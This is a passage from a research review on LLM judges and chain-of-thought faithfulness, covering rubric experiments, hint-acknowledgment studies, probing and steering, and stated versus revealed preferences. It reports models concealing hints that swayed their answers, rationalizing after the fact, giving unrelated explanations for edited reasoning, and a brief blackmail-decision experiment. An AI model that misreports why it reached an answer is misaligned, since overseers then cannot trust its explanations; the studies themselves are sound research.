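The meta-rubric is fixed in advance, but the criteria and weights are set separately for each pair. Jia and colleagues argue that no fixed rubric can anticipate what will matter in every comparison. Calculating the total outside the model ensures that the result follows from the stated weights and scores. This does not prevent constructed criteria, because the judge chooses the weights after listing the differences.

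### What the criteria step adds

These judges often outperform the models they started from, but they also had extra training and wrote more reasoning. To isolate the effect of writing criteria, researchers need to compare versions that are otherwise as similar as possible. The table gives the closest comparisons in these papers. RewardBench, used in several rows, is a collection of paired answers in which one is known to be better.

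| Judge | Test | Score without criteria (%) | Score with self-written criteria or plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | Difficult chat questions from RewardBench | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | Instruction following | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, no extra training | Difficult chat questions from RewardBench | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, no extra training | Instruction following | 56.1 | 55.8 |
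| DeepSeek-GRM | Average of several benchmarks | 67.5 | 69.9 |
| Early version of RM-R1 | RewardBench | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Early version of EvalPlanner | RewardBench | 86.2 | 83.9 with a list of criteria, 86.8 with a free-form plan |

The RM-R1 comparison probably isolates the effect of rubrics best, because both versions went through the same kind of training and could reason before answering. Rubrics added 0.6 points on RewardBench, compared with 3.7 points from the training alone. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly one point, so the gain from rubrics could be due to chance.

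Writing principles made a larger difference to DeepSeek-GRM, at 2.4 points, but that model had been trained to write them. Principles written without that training helped in only one of the four comparisons. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led GPT-4o to the right answer, scores in all four comparisons were 1.2 to 8.9 points higher than with no principles. They conclude that good principles improve judgment, but they seem to have selected the principles using the right answers to the same questions. If so, the principles could have contained hints about which answer to choose.

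In the EvalPlanner comparison, a model trained to write a list of criteria did worse than one trained to give only the verdict. A model trained to write a free-form plan, which might include a worked solution or tests for code, did slightly better. All these versions learned from mathematics problems, where solving the problem probably helps more than listing the qualities of a good answer. Criteria could still help with more subjective tasks.

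Zhang and colleagues instead kept the judge the same and changed where the rubric came from. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers. They looked for pairs that would be hard to judge, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded.

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Rubric written by the model (%) | Rubric written by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
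| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Models' own rubrics improved accuracy by 1.6 to 19 points, but some of that gain may come from extra reasoning, since the judges without a rubric answered immediately. Replacing a model's rubric with a human one added another 22 to 28 points. This second gain comes mainly from what the rubrics contained, since the judge had a rubric both times and neither the people nor the models had seen the answers when they wrote the rubrics.

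This helps explain why GPT-4o did worse in Shen and colleagues' experiment when it wrote its rubric from the question alone. Pre-commitment doesn't have to lower accuracy, but it demands more of whoever writes the criteria, and models often leave out important ones. The automatic methods that Zhang and colleagues examined recovered 26% to 54% of the requirements people wrote, and 54% to 76% of the models' requirements matched nothing in the human rubrics. Some of these might still have been reasonable, since the researchers counted any requirement without a human equivalent as an error.

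One instruction in the benchmark is to calculate savings from an amount of 120,000 over 30 years, with no interest rate given. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the omission and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic. The judge applies its criteria consistently but fails the content test, because it prefers an answer that assumes a rate of 3% to one that asks for the rate.

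GPT-4o-mini was no more accurate with more of its own rubrics, scoring 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 75.4% with two human-written requirements to 85.3% with eight. The gap may differ in size on ordinary questions, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs that mislead models. They also had people review the human rubrics and check some of them against other answers.

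### Agreement, consistency and resistance to cues

A judge model can improve in different ways. It can agree with people more often, give the same result more reliably when it judges a case again, or get better at ignoring irrelevant cues. A judge that declares every pair a tie is perfectly consistent and unaffected by labels, but it can't identify the better answer. A judge that always picks the longer answer is also consistent, and may often agree with people who like detail, but it will choose a worse answer if padding makes it longer.

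Most of the comparisons above measure agreement with a reference choice, which comes from human preferences in some benchmarks and from known correct answers in others. On several benchmarks, EvalPlanner's results also measure consistency, because Saha and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the better answer in both orders. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads judges, EvalPlanner built on Llama 3.1 scored 80.0%, compared with 64.9% for Llama 3.1 itself. Because the score combines agreement and consistency, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recognising better answers and how much from being less influenced by their order.

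Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-GRM judge the same answers repeatedly, writing new principles each time, and added up the scores. Its agreement improved, with the average result rising from 67.9 with one sample to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Repeating the process helps only if the samples differ, so the criteria or scores must vary somewhat between runs. This variation helps the combined judgment, but a developer who wants the same decision every time would consider it a fault.

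RULERS comes closest to testing whether locking criteria makes scores more consistent. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The measure penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

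| Task | Full system | Without locked criteria | Without cited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Text generated from data | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Removing either part lowered agreement on all four tasks, which suggests that both help, but each difference is small compared with its margin of error. RULERS also adjusts its scores to match the marks people gave a sample of 200 items, which accounts for some of its advantage over simpler methods. When Hong and colleagues applied the same adjustment to a judge that simply read the rubric and gave a score, its agreement on the argumentative essays rose from 0.46 to 0.54, still well below the full system's 0.71.

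The RULERS paper tested stability by reversing the order of the criteria and then rewording them. Its method's agreement with human scores changed relatively little. But a judge can agree equally well with people under two versions of a rubric while giving many individual essays different scores, because new mistakes can replace old ones. A more direct test would be to score each essay several times and count how often its score changed.

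Neither RULERS nor the evidence-first procedure has been shown to produce all three kinds of improvement. Hong and colleagues did not add misleading labels to the essays, and Tapwal and colleagues did not test whether recording evidence first helps a judge pick the summary that people prefer. This missing evidence matters most when a judge supplies rewards for training another model. If the judge declares a tie nine times out of ten, a misleading label will rarely change the reward, but the other model will learn little about which of its answers are better.

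## Whether the answer is settled before the reasons are written

Stating criteria can guide a verdict only if the verdict is still undecided. Norton and colleagues found that people were already forming justifications while they evaluated candidates. A language model could have a similar problem. It processes the whole question before it writes a word, and for an easy question that may be enough to settle the answer.

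Researchers have three main ways to check whether a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasons. They can add a biasing cue to the question and see whether the reasoning mentions it. They can cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Or they can try to read the answer from the model's internal activity before it starts writing.

### Adding a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

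*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) made the first method well known. Some prompts suggested an answer, and others included worked examples in which the right option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their reasoning gave other grounds. The paper also took ambiguous questions about two people from an existing test of social bias and added weak evidence about each person. A model that followed a stereotype could then cite whichever evidence supported it, much as people who preferred Michael for police chief could cite his degrees.

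Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

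Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 open models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. "Consistency" hints, which make an answer look like one the model has already given, had the lowest rate of any kind, 35.5%. They put the model in roughly the position of someone who has already taken a side.

The measured rates depend on how researchers classify the responses and which part they read. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission, although final answers are also much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

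A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that it settled on the answer at the start. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) studied 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They pasted its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with progressively longer openings. The share of runs that ended at the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the pasted text got longer.

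On this evidence, the hint influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The models wrote "Wait" 30% less often when they had seen a hint. The written reasoning was biased, but it helped produce the answer, so it was closer to constructed criteria than to rationalization in the narrow sense.

### Rationalization without a planted cue

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same fault in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of comparisons in which the second question reversed the first, so that one answer had to be yes and the other no. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200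 runs, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 runs, sometimes changing its standard to suit that answer by arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no, and its errors went in the same direction as that lean. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning stage.

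Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation. Rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts and reach a different answer because of them, which wouldn't be rationalization. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues compared the facts that changed a model's answer with the facts it cited in its explanation. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman in 70%. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

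To turn this into a score, they had another model edit each question by changing or removing one fact at a time. The causal effect of a fact is the average difference between the model's answers to the edited and the original questions:

CE = average of D(P(answer | edited question) ‖ P(answer | original question))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Faithfulness is the correlation, across the facts in a question, between each fact's effect and how often the explanations cite it. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With so few questions, the differences between models could be due to chance.

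One question that Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. The model almost always said that the information was insufficient. Its explanations always discussed what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answer, and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the model often picked the man who had asked for help. Safety training had probably made it cautious about judging a poor man, and insufficient information was an acceptable reason for not answering.

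*Walk the Talk?* tests whether the facts a model cites affected its answer, but does not show when the model reached that answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates a similar test for hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and reports only factors that changed the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

### Cutting or altering the reasoning

If the reasoning produced the answer, removing it should often change the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in cases that small models had answered correctly. They tested five models on four tasks, and in 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed.

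They also replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, this changed more than half of each model's answers, even though reasoning had done little to improve accuracy on that task. A model can therefore have an answer without needing its reasoning, and still change that answer when the reasoning it is given supports a different one.

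Evaluative answers can be just as easy to change. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, each model included the expected name, such as Einstein, in over 99% of its lists. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, such as one saying that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists, 14% of Qwen3-8B's and 7% of Qwen3-235B's.

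This is strong evidence that written text can override an almost certain verdict, but weaker evidence that a stated criterion can, because the inserted sentence gave the conclusion along with the reason. A fairer test would insert only a principle, such as that a scientist's public reputation matters, and leave the model to apply it. When Hao and colleagues asked why the name was missing, Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-8B 14%. Otherwise the models typically gave an unrelated explanation, such as that they had wanted a variety of fields.

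Edits can also make reasoning look less important than it is. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or copied from elsewhere had little effect on the decision, but sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had a much larger effect, apparently because they fit what came before.

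### Reading the answer from internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple statistical model that tries to predict something from them. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged those from cases in which the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other:

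w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The probe gives a higher probability of yes the more closely a new case's activations point in the direction w. Its success is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen yes case scores higher than a randomly chosen no case. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over the five models, calculated from the paper's results.

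| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 |

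When reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model had written anything, but its predictions were less reliable when reasoning helped.

Being able to predict a model's answer doesn't prove that the answer is already settled. If sound reasoning about a simple case nearly always leads to the same answer, a probe could succeed by recognising the kind of case. Cox and colleagues therefore added multiples of w to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. This changed answers more often than adding equally large changes in random directions. Some of the reasoning then included a made-up fact that fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Other reasoning stayed accurate, but the conclusion didn't follow from it. Because the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, it may have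 partly changed the final word directly rather than through the reasoning. It also had little success in the one model they tested that had been trained to reason.

Steering worked better on reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether a model would call an outside tool. Before any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 in two small models on two sets of tasks. At its strongest, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction of the push. In one example, the user asks for a song, but the only tool available changes the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play music, while with steering, its reasoning mentions the same problem but still arrives at setting the volume to 100.

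Probes are worse at predicting whether a hint will sway a model. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this on three small models and got AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82 before the reasoning began. These scores are well above chance, but low enough that the outcome could still depend on what the model writes. When the model chose the hinted answer, the probe was about as good as GPT-5 nano at telling whether the hint was responsible, although GPT-5 nano could read the full reasoning.

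### Walking to the car wash

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether a user who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Over 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation in the other 6.

Jo varied the instructions, ran each version 20 times with the reasoning stage off and 20 times with it on, and counted how often the first recommendation was to walk. STAR is an answer format (situation, task, action, result). The profile stated that the car was in the user's driveway.

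| Instructions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Role only | 90% | 90% |
| Role and STAR format | 100% | 100% |
| Role and profile | 100% | 85% |
| Role, STAR format and profile | 100% | 85% |

Jo suggests that putting "Action" early in the format fixes the answer. The evidence for this is weak. Adding the format to the role raised the rate from 18 of 20 runs to all 20, which could easily be chance. With the profile included, the format made no difference.

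Reasoning didn't solve the problem either. It seemed to help in a first attempt, but that was because a length limit cut off many runs before they reached an answer. In one typical run, the model compared walking speed, weather and effort, briefly raised the question of where the car was, and recommended walking. Those criteria make sense for most short trips, but they leave out the one that decides this case.

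The 85–100% figures count wrong recommendations but don't show when the model settled on them. A model that reasoned honestly but overlooked the car would produce the same figures. Jo also tried to score whether the answer came before the reasoning, but dropped that measure because it didn't agree well enough with human labels.

The claim that the model committed early therefore rests on evidence from its internal activity. Jo used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings taken from unrelated text. The 15 included five of the six runs that then recommended driving, which suggests that walking was a default that the model occasionally overrode.

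Jo calls these results preliminary. They come from one small model, one question and one layer of the network. The readings had no significant trend as the recommendation approached, so they can't show when the model committed to an answer. The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. When the activations included the recommendation to walk, it identified the answer in 11 of 16 cases if asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but in only 2 of 16 if asked what answer the model would give.

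### When the model needs its reasoning

A model does a limited amount of computation before each token, so it can't solve some problems before it starts writing. It can then use written steps as memory, storing one result while it works out the next. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) finds growing evidence for this, although models also take shortcuts in parallel with the written steps.

Arithmetic gives the clearest example. Kudo and colleagues trained probes to read the answers to problems with several steps. The probes found the final answer 18% of the time before the model wrote its reasoning, and found results 95% to 100% of the time during it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) repeated the first measurement and got 32%, so the answer was still usually not readable at that point. Probes found an intermediate result more often, in 64% of cases, but the model didn't seem to use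 it. In a check of 40 pairs of problems, replacing the activations at those points never changed the intermediate result that the model wrote. Probes in general can find information that doesn't affect what the model does.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They kept only cases where the model failed to answer correctly without reasoning and the full reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. The model usually arrived at its final answer suddenly, often from one sentence to the next. Depending on the task, this happened 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma model and 43% to 68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b.

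The text before that point affected the answer more than the text after it. On competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when the researchers changed a fifth of the numbers before that point, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because when they changed the earlier numbers they also removed the rest of the reasoning, where the model might have noticed the errors. In later passages the model often expressed doubt or said it would check its work, but these passages rarely affected the answer.

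The same model can also settle on an answer before reasoning on some questions and reach it through reasoning on others. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict two large reasoning models' answers from their internal activations, and had another model read the reasoning and report when it indicated an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the general questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the science questions, it wrote some of its reasoning after it had already reached an answer.

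Boppana and colleagues also compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 of different sizes on the general-knowledge questions, and the answer was generally readable earlier in the larger ones. A larger model may be able to immediately answer a question that a small model has to work through. If this holds for evaluation too, a stronger judge model may settle more of its verdicts before it writes any criteria.

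### Easy verdicts and close ones

Many evaluative judgments seem to be of the easy kind. Cox and colleagues tested four tasks, of which judging whether behaviour is acceptable is the most like grading an answer or assessing a candidate. The models' verdicts on that task were almost perfectly predictable before they reasoned, and reasoning didn't make them more accurate. When a judge model compares a good answer with an obviously bad one, its criteria probably describe a preference it already has. This does little harm if the preference is sound, but quick verdicts can be easy to bias. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that hints changed answers to commonsense questions more often than answers to algebra problems.

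Close cases are harder because each option is better in some way, whereas a long calculation is hard because it has many steps. A model that skips those steps will usually get the calculation wrong, but it can choose between two police chiefs without weighing their strengths. The evidence that models need their reasoning comes mostly from mathematics, logic and science, so it doesn't show that they use it to settle a close choice between values.

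*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) presented models with moral dilemmas in which people faced high-stakes decisions, and asked whether each person would find a certain action acceptable. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when the person felt torn but gave one value priority. When the person held both values equally, the right answer was "ambiguous", which GPT-5 gave 24% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 51% of the time. Reasoning that failed often committed to one side early or too strongly. In one example, Qwen3-32B went back and forth between a customer's consent and an employee's job, wrote that "maybe" the action was a necessary evil, and then answered with a flat no.

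In most model families that Lee and colleagues compared, reasoning models did worse on these balanced cases than older models without a reasoning stage, but better on clear ones. The models also differed in age and training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

Developers can make a close judgment more like a calculation by computing the verdict from intermediate scores, as the evidence-first procedure and the Open Rubric System do. But if the model formed a preference when it read the case, that preference can still affect each score.

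## Whether stated criteria match actual decisions

A judge can write down its criteria, score every option on them and still decide on some other basis. One decision rarely shows whether this has happened, because many weights lead to the same decision. When the police panel in the opening example hires candidate A, an observer learns only that street experience had a weight above 5/9, and would need to see many more decisions to narrow that range.

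### Recovering weights from choices

To find a judge's revealed weights (the importance that its choices imply for each criterion), researchers show it many pairs of options whose features vary independently, record which option it picks, and calculate the weights that best predict those picks. The usual method is logistic regression, which assumes that

Pr(the judge picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = Σ βᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

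Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two options' scores on criterion i. The coefficient βᵢ is how much a one-point lead on that criterion adds to A's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge picks A. Fitting the model finds the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable. If the coefficients are all positive, dividing each by their total gives weights that add up to 100%.

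Suppose a panel says that street experience counts for 50%, education for 30% and the interview for 20%. A researcher shows the panel several hundred pairs of candidates who differ by one point on a single criterion.

| Criterion | Stated weight | How often a one-point lead wins | Log-odds (β) | Revealed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street experience | 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 20% |
| Education | 30% | 60% | 0.41 | 20% |
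| Interview | 20% | 77% | 1.21 | 60% |

The panel now compares two finalists, C and D. C scores 8 on street experience, 7 on education and 5 in the interview, and D scores 5, 6 and 8. By the panel's stated weights, C should win by 7.1 to 5.9. By its revealed weights, D wins by 7.0 to 6.0, and the formula predicts that the panel will pick D about 88% of the time.

Real experiments usually vary several features at once. Regression can still separate their effects unless the features always vary together. If the best-educated candidates also gave the best interviews, nobody could tell from the choices which had mattered.

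Revealed weights summarize a pattern of choices, and the judge may not have calculated anything like a weighted sum. A mismatch with the stated criteria also doesn't show whether the criteria or the choices should change. The panel may have chosen sensibly but described its method inaccurately, or a good interview may have distracted it from criteria it was right to state.

Many studies report the match as a correlation, which is 1 when the stated and revealed weights rise and fall together, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. For this panel it is −0.76. But the correlation can be high even when the two sets of weights differ greatly. If the revealed weights had been 36%, 33% and 31%, the correlation would have been almost 1, even though the panel would have treated the three criteria nearly alike after claiming to care most about street experience.

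### How well people know their own weights

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and mostly work out explanations afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues found in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) that people often know much more than that, at least about everyday choices.

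In three studies, each with about 300 people, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

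About half of the people choosing homes had an easy task, because they relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them and the few people choosing films who did the same, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Older studies had found less self-knowledge, perhaps because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes together. Morris and colleagues estimate that only 40% of their participants did so, while the rest took shortcuts.

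People might also have inferred their weights by recalling their choices. To test this, the researchers showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about how that person had decided. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that people have some direct knowledge of how they choose.

This baseline is a limited guide to hiring. Participants reported their weights after choosing, so the study does not show how well people can predict their weights beforehand. Participants also had little reason to hide a preference for large kitchens. And people who report their weights accurately may still have adjusted them to favour an option they already preferred.

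### Teaching a model its weights, then asking for them

A language model that reports sensible weights may only be repeating what most people would say. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. They drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

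They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never mentioned the weights. When the models made 5,000 new choices, their revealed weights correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random ones, so both had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the revealed ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from versions without this training barely correlated with the revealed weights (0.10 and −0.01).

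The reports improved when Plunkett and colleagues trained the models further on the correct weights for half of the characters. When tested on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with new characters whose preferences the researchers had not taught the models, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This second result is less conclusive because a model could use the same common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to describe what he would look for in one, without drawing on any information about its own workings.

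The trained models look about as accurate as people, but the figures aren't strictly comparable, because Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights of all the characters. The results also don't prove that the models examined themselves, since learning to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes. Still, when asked, a model can sometimes report weights that are informative about its choices without seeing those choices.

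### Stated costs in medical decisions

Models did much worse when they had to describe preferences that nobody had deliberately trained into them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or infant crying. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The "weights" here are how much a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral each count against a decision.

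A model's choices show how heavily it weighs each kind of error only if the researcher also knows what probability it assigned to the illness. Someone who treats a patient with a 10% chance of disease must consider a missed illness far worse, relative to a false alarm, than someone who treats only at 60%. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model separately for a probability. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness has a loss of m and the probability of illness is p. Leaving deferral aside, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 1 − p and ruling it out has an expected loss of pm, so the model should diagnose illness when p is above 1/(1 + m). A model that rates a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm should start diagnosing at about 9%. If it starts only at 20%, its choices imply that a missed illness is four times as bad.

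The models often overstated how much weight they gave to missed illness in their decisions. The table shows how often a model's actual decision matched the one implied by each set of costs.

| Model | Costs it stated for the task in general | Costs it stated for a particular patient | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
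| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

With three options, random guessing would match a third of the decisions. GPT-5's stated costs matched fewer than that when it did little reasoning. Seeing the patient's details first made little difference in most cases, but it made DeepSeek-R1's statements less accurate. The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose those costs to fit the decisions. Some models also deferred nearly every time in certain settings, and a near-zero fitted cost for deferral is enough to match that. But even for Llama, whose decisions were the hardest to fit, stated costs did no better than fitted ones.

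The penalties implied by the model's decisions were not stable either. Adding the model's own probability estimate to the prompt made it defer less, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. The written estimate therefore changed the trade-off as well as informing it.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use, which is close to giving a judge a weighted rubric. The revealed costs usually moved towards the instructed ones, but often stopped short or overshot. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did so most often. Developers who specify weights in a prompt therefore need to check the model's decisions to see which weights it applies.

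### General principles and particular choices

A statement such as "fairness matters more than loyalty" is a much looser commitment than a set of weights for the specific case. It doesn't specify how much fairness should give way to loyalty when little fairness is at stake. A choice that seems to contradict the statement may therefore be an exception the judge would have openly acknowledged.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the principles models favour in general with the choices they make in specific scenarios. The researchers worded each of 23 general questions in ten ways and measured how often a model favoured a principle, then how often its choices in several related scenarios followed that principle. The two rates differed by an average of 37.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 35.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took sides in the scenarios but gave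 neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

A model's decision can differ from what its stated criteria seem to imply without contradicting them. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and it had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians. When swerving would have hit two people, it chose not to swerve. A strict utilitarian would still swerve, but the model had never said that sacrificing two lives to save five was acceptable.

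In another case, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should earn according to their contribution. It also had to explain why someone who had contributed 5% less than everyone else insisted on an equal bonus. It said that a colleague would do this to get more money, but when the prompt said "you", it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure. The second answer is suspiciously generous, but both questions were about the person's motives, not the size of the bonus.

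General statements are no better at showing which models behave well. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with how the models wrote reference letters, recommended neighbourhoods to people moving house, or gave advice on personal dilemmas. Models with less sexist or racist questionnaire answers tended to show more bias in the tasks, and the correlations for morality were weak or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low for sexism but filled women's reference letters with praise for their warmth.

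The questionnaires are part of the problem. A blunt statement about women probably triggers safety training that a request for a letter does not. Some models' answers also depended too heavily on layout to predict much. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

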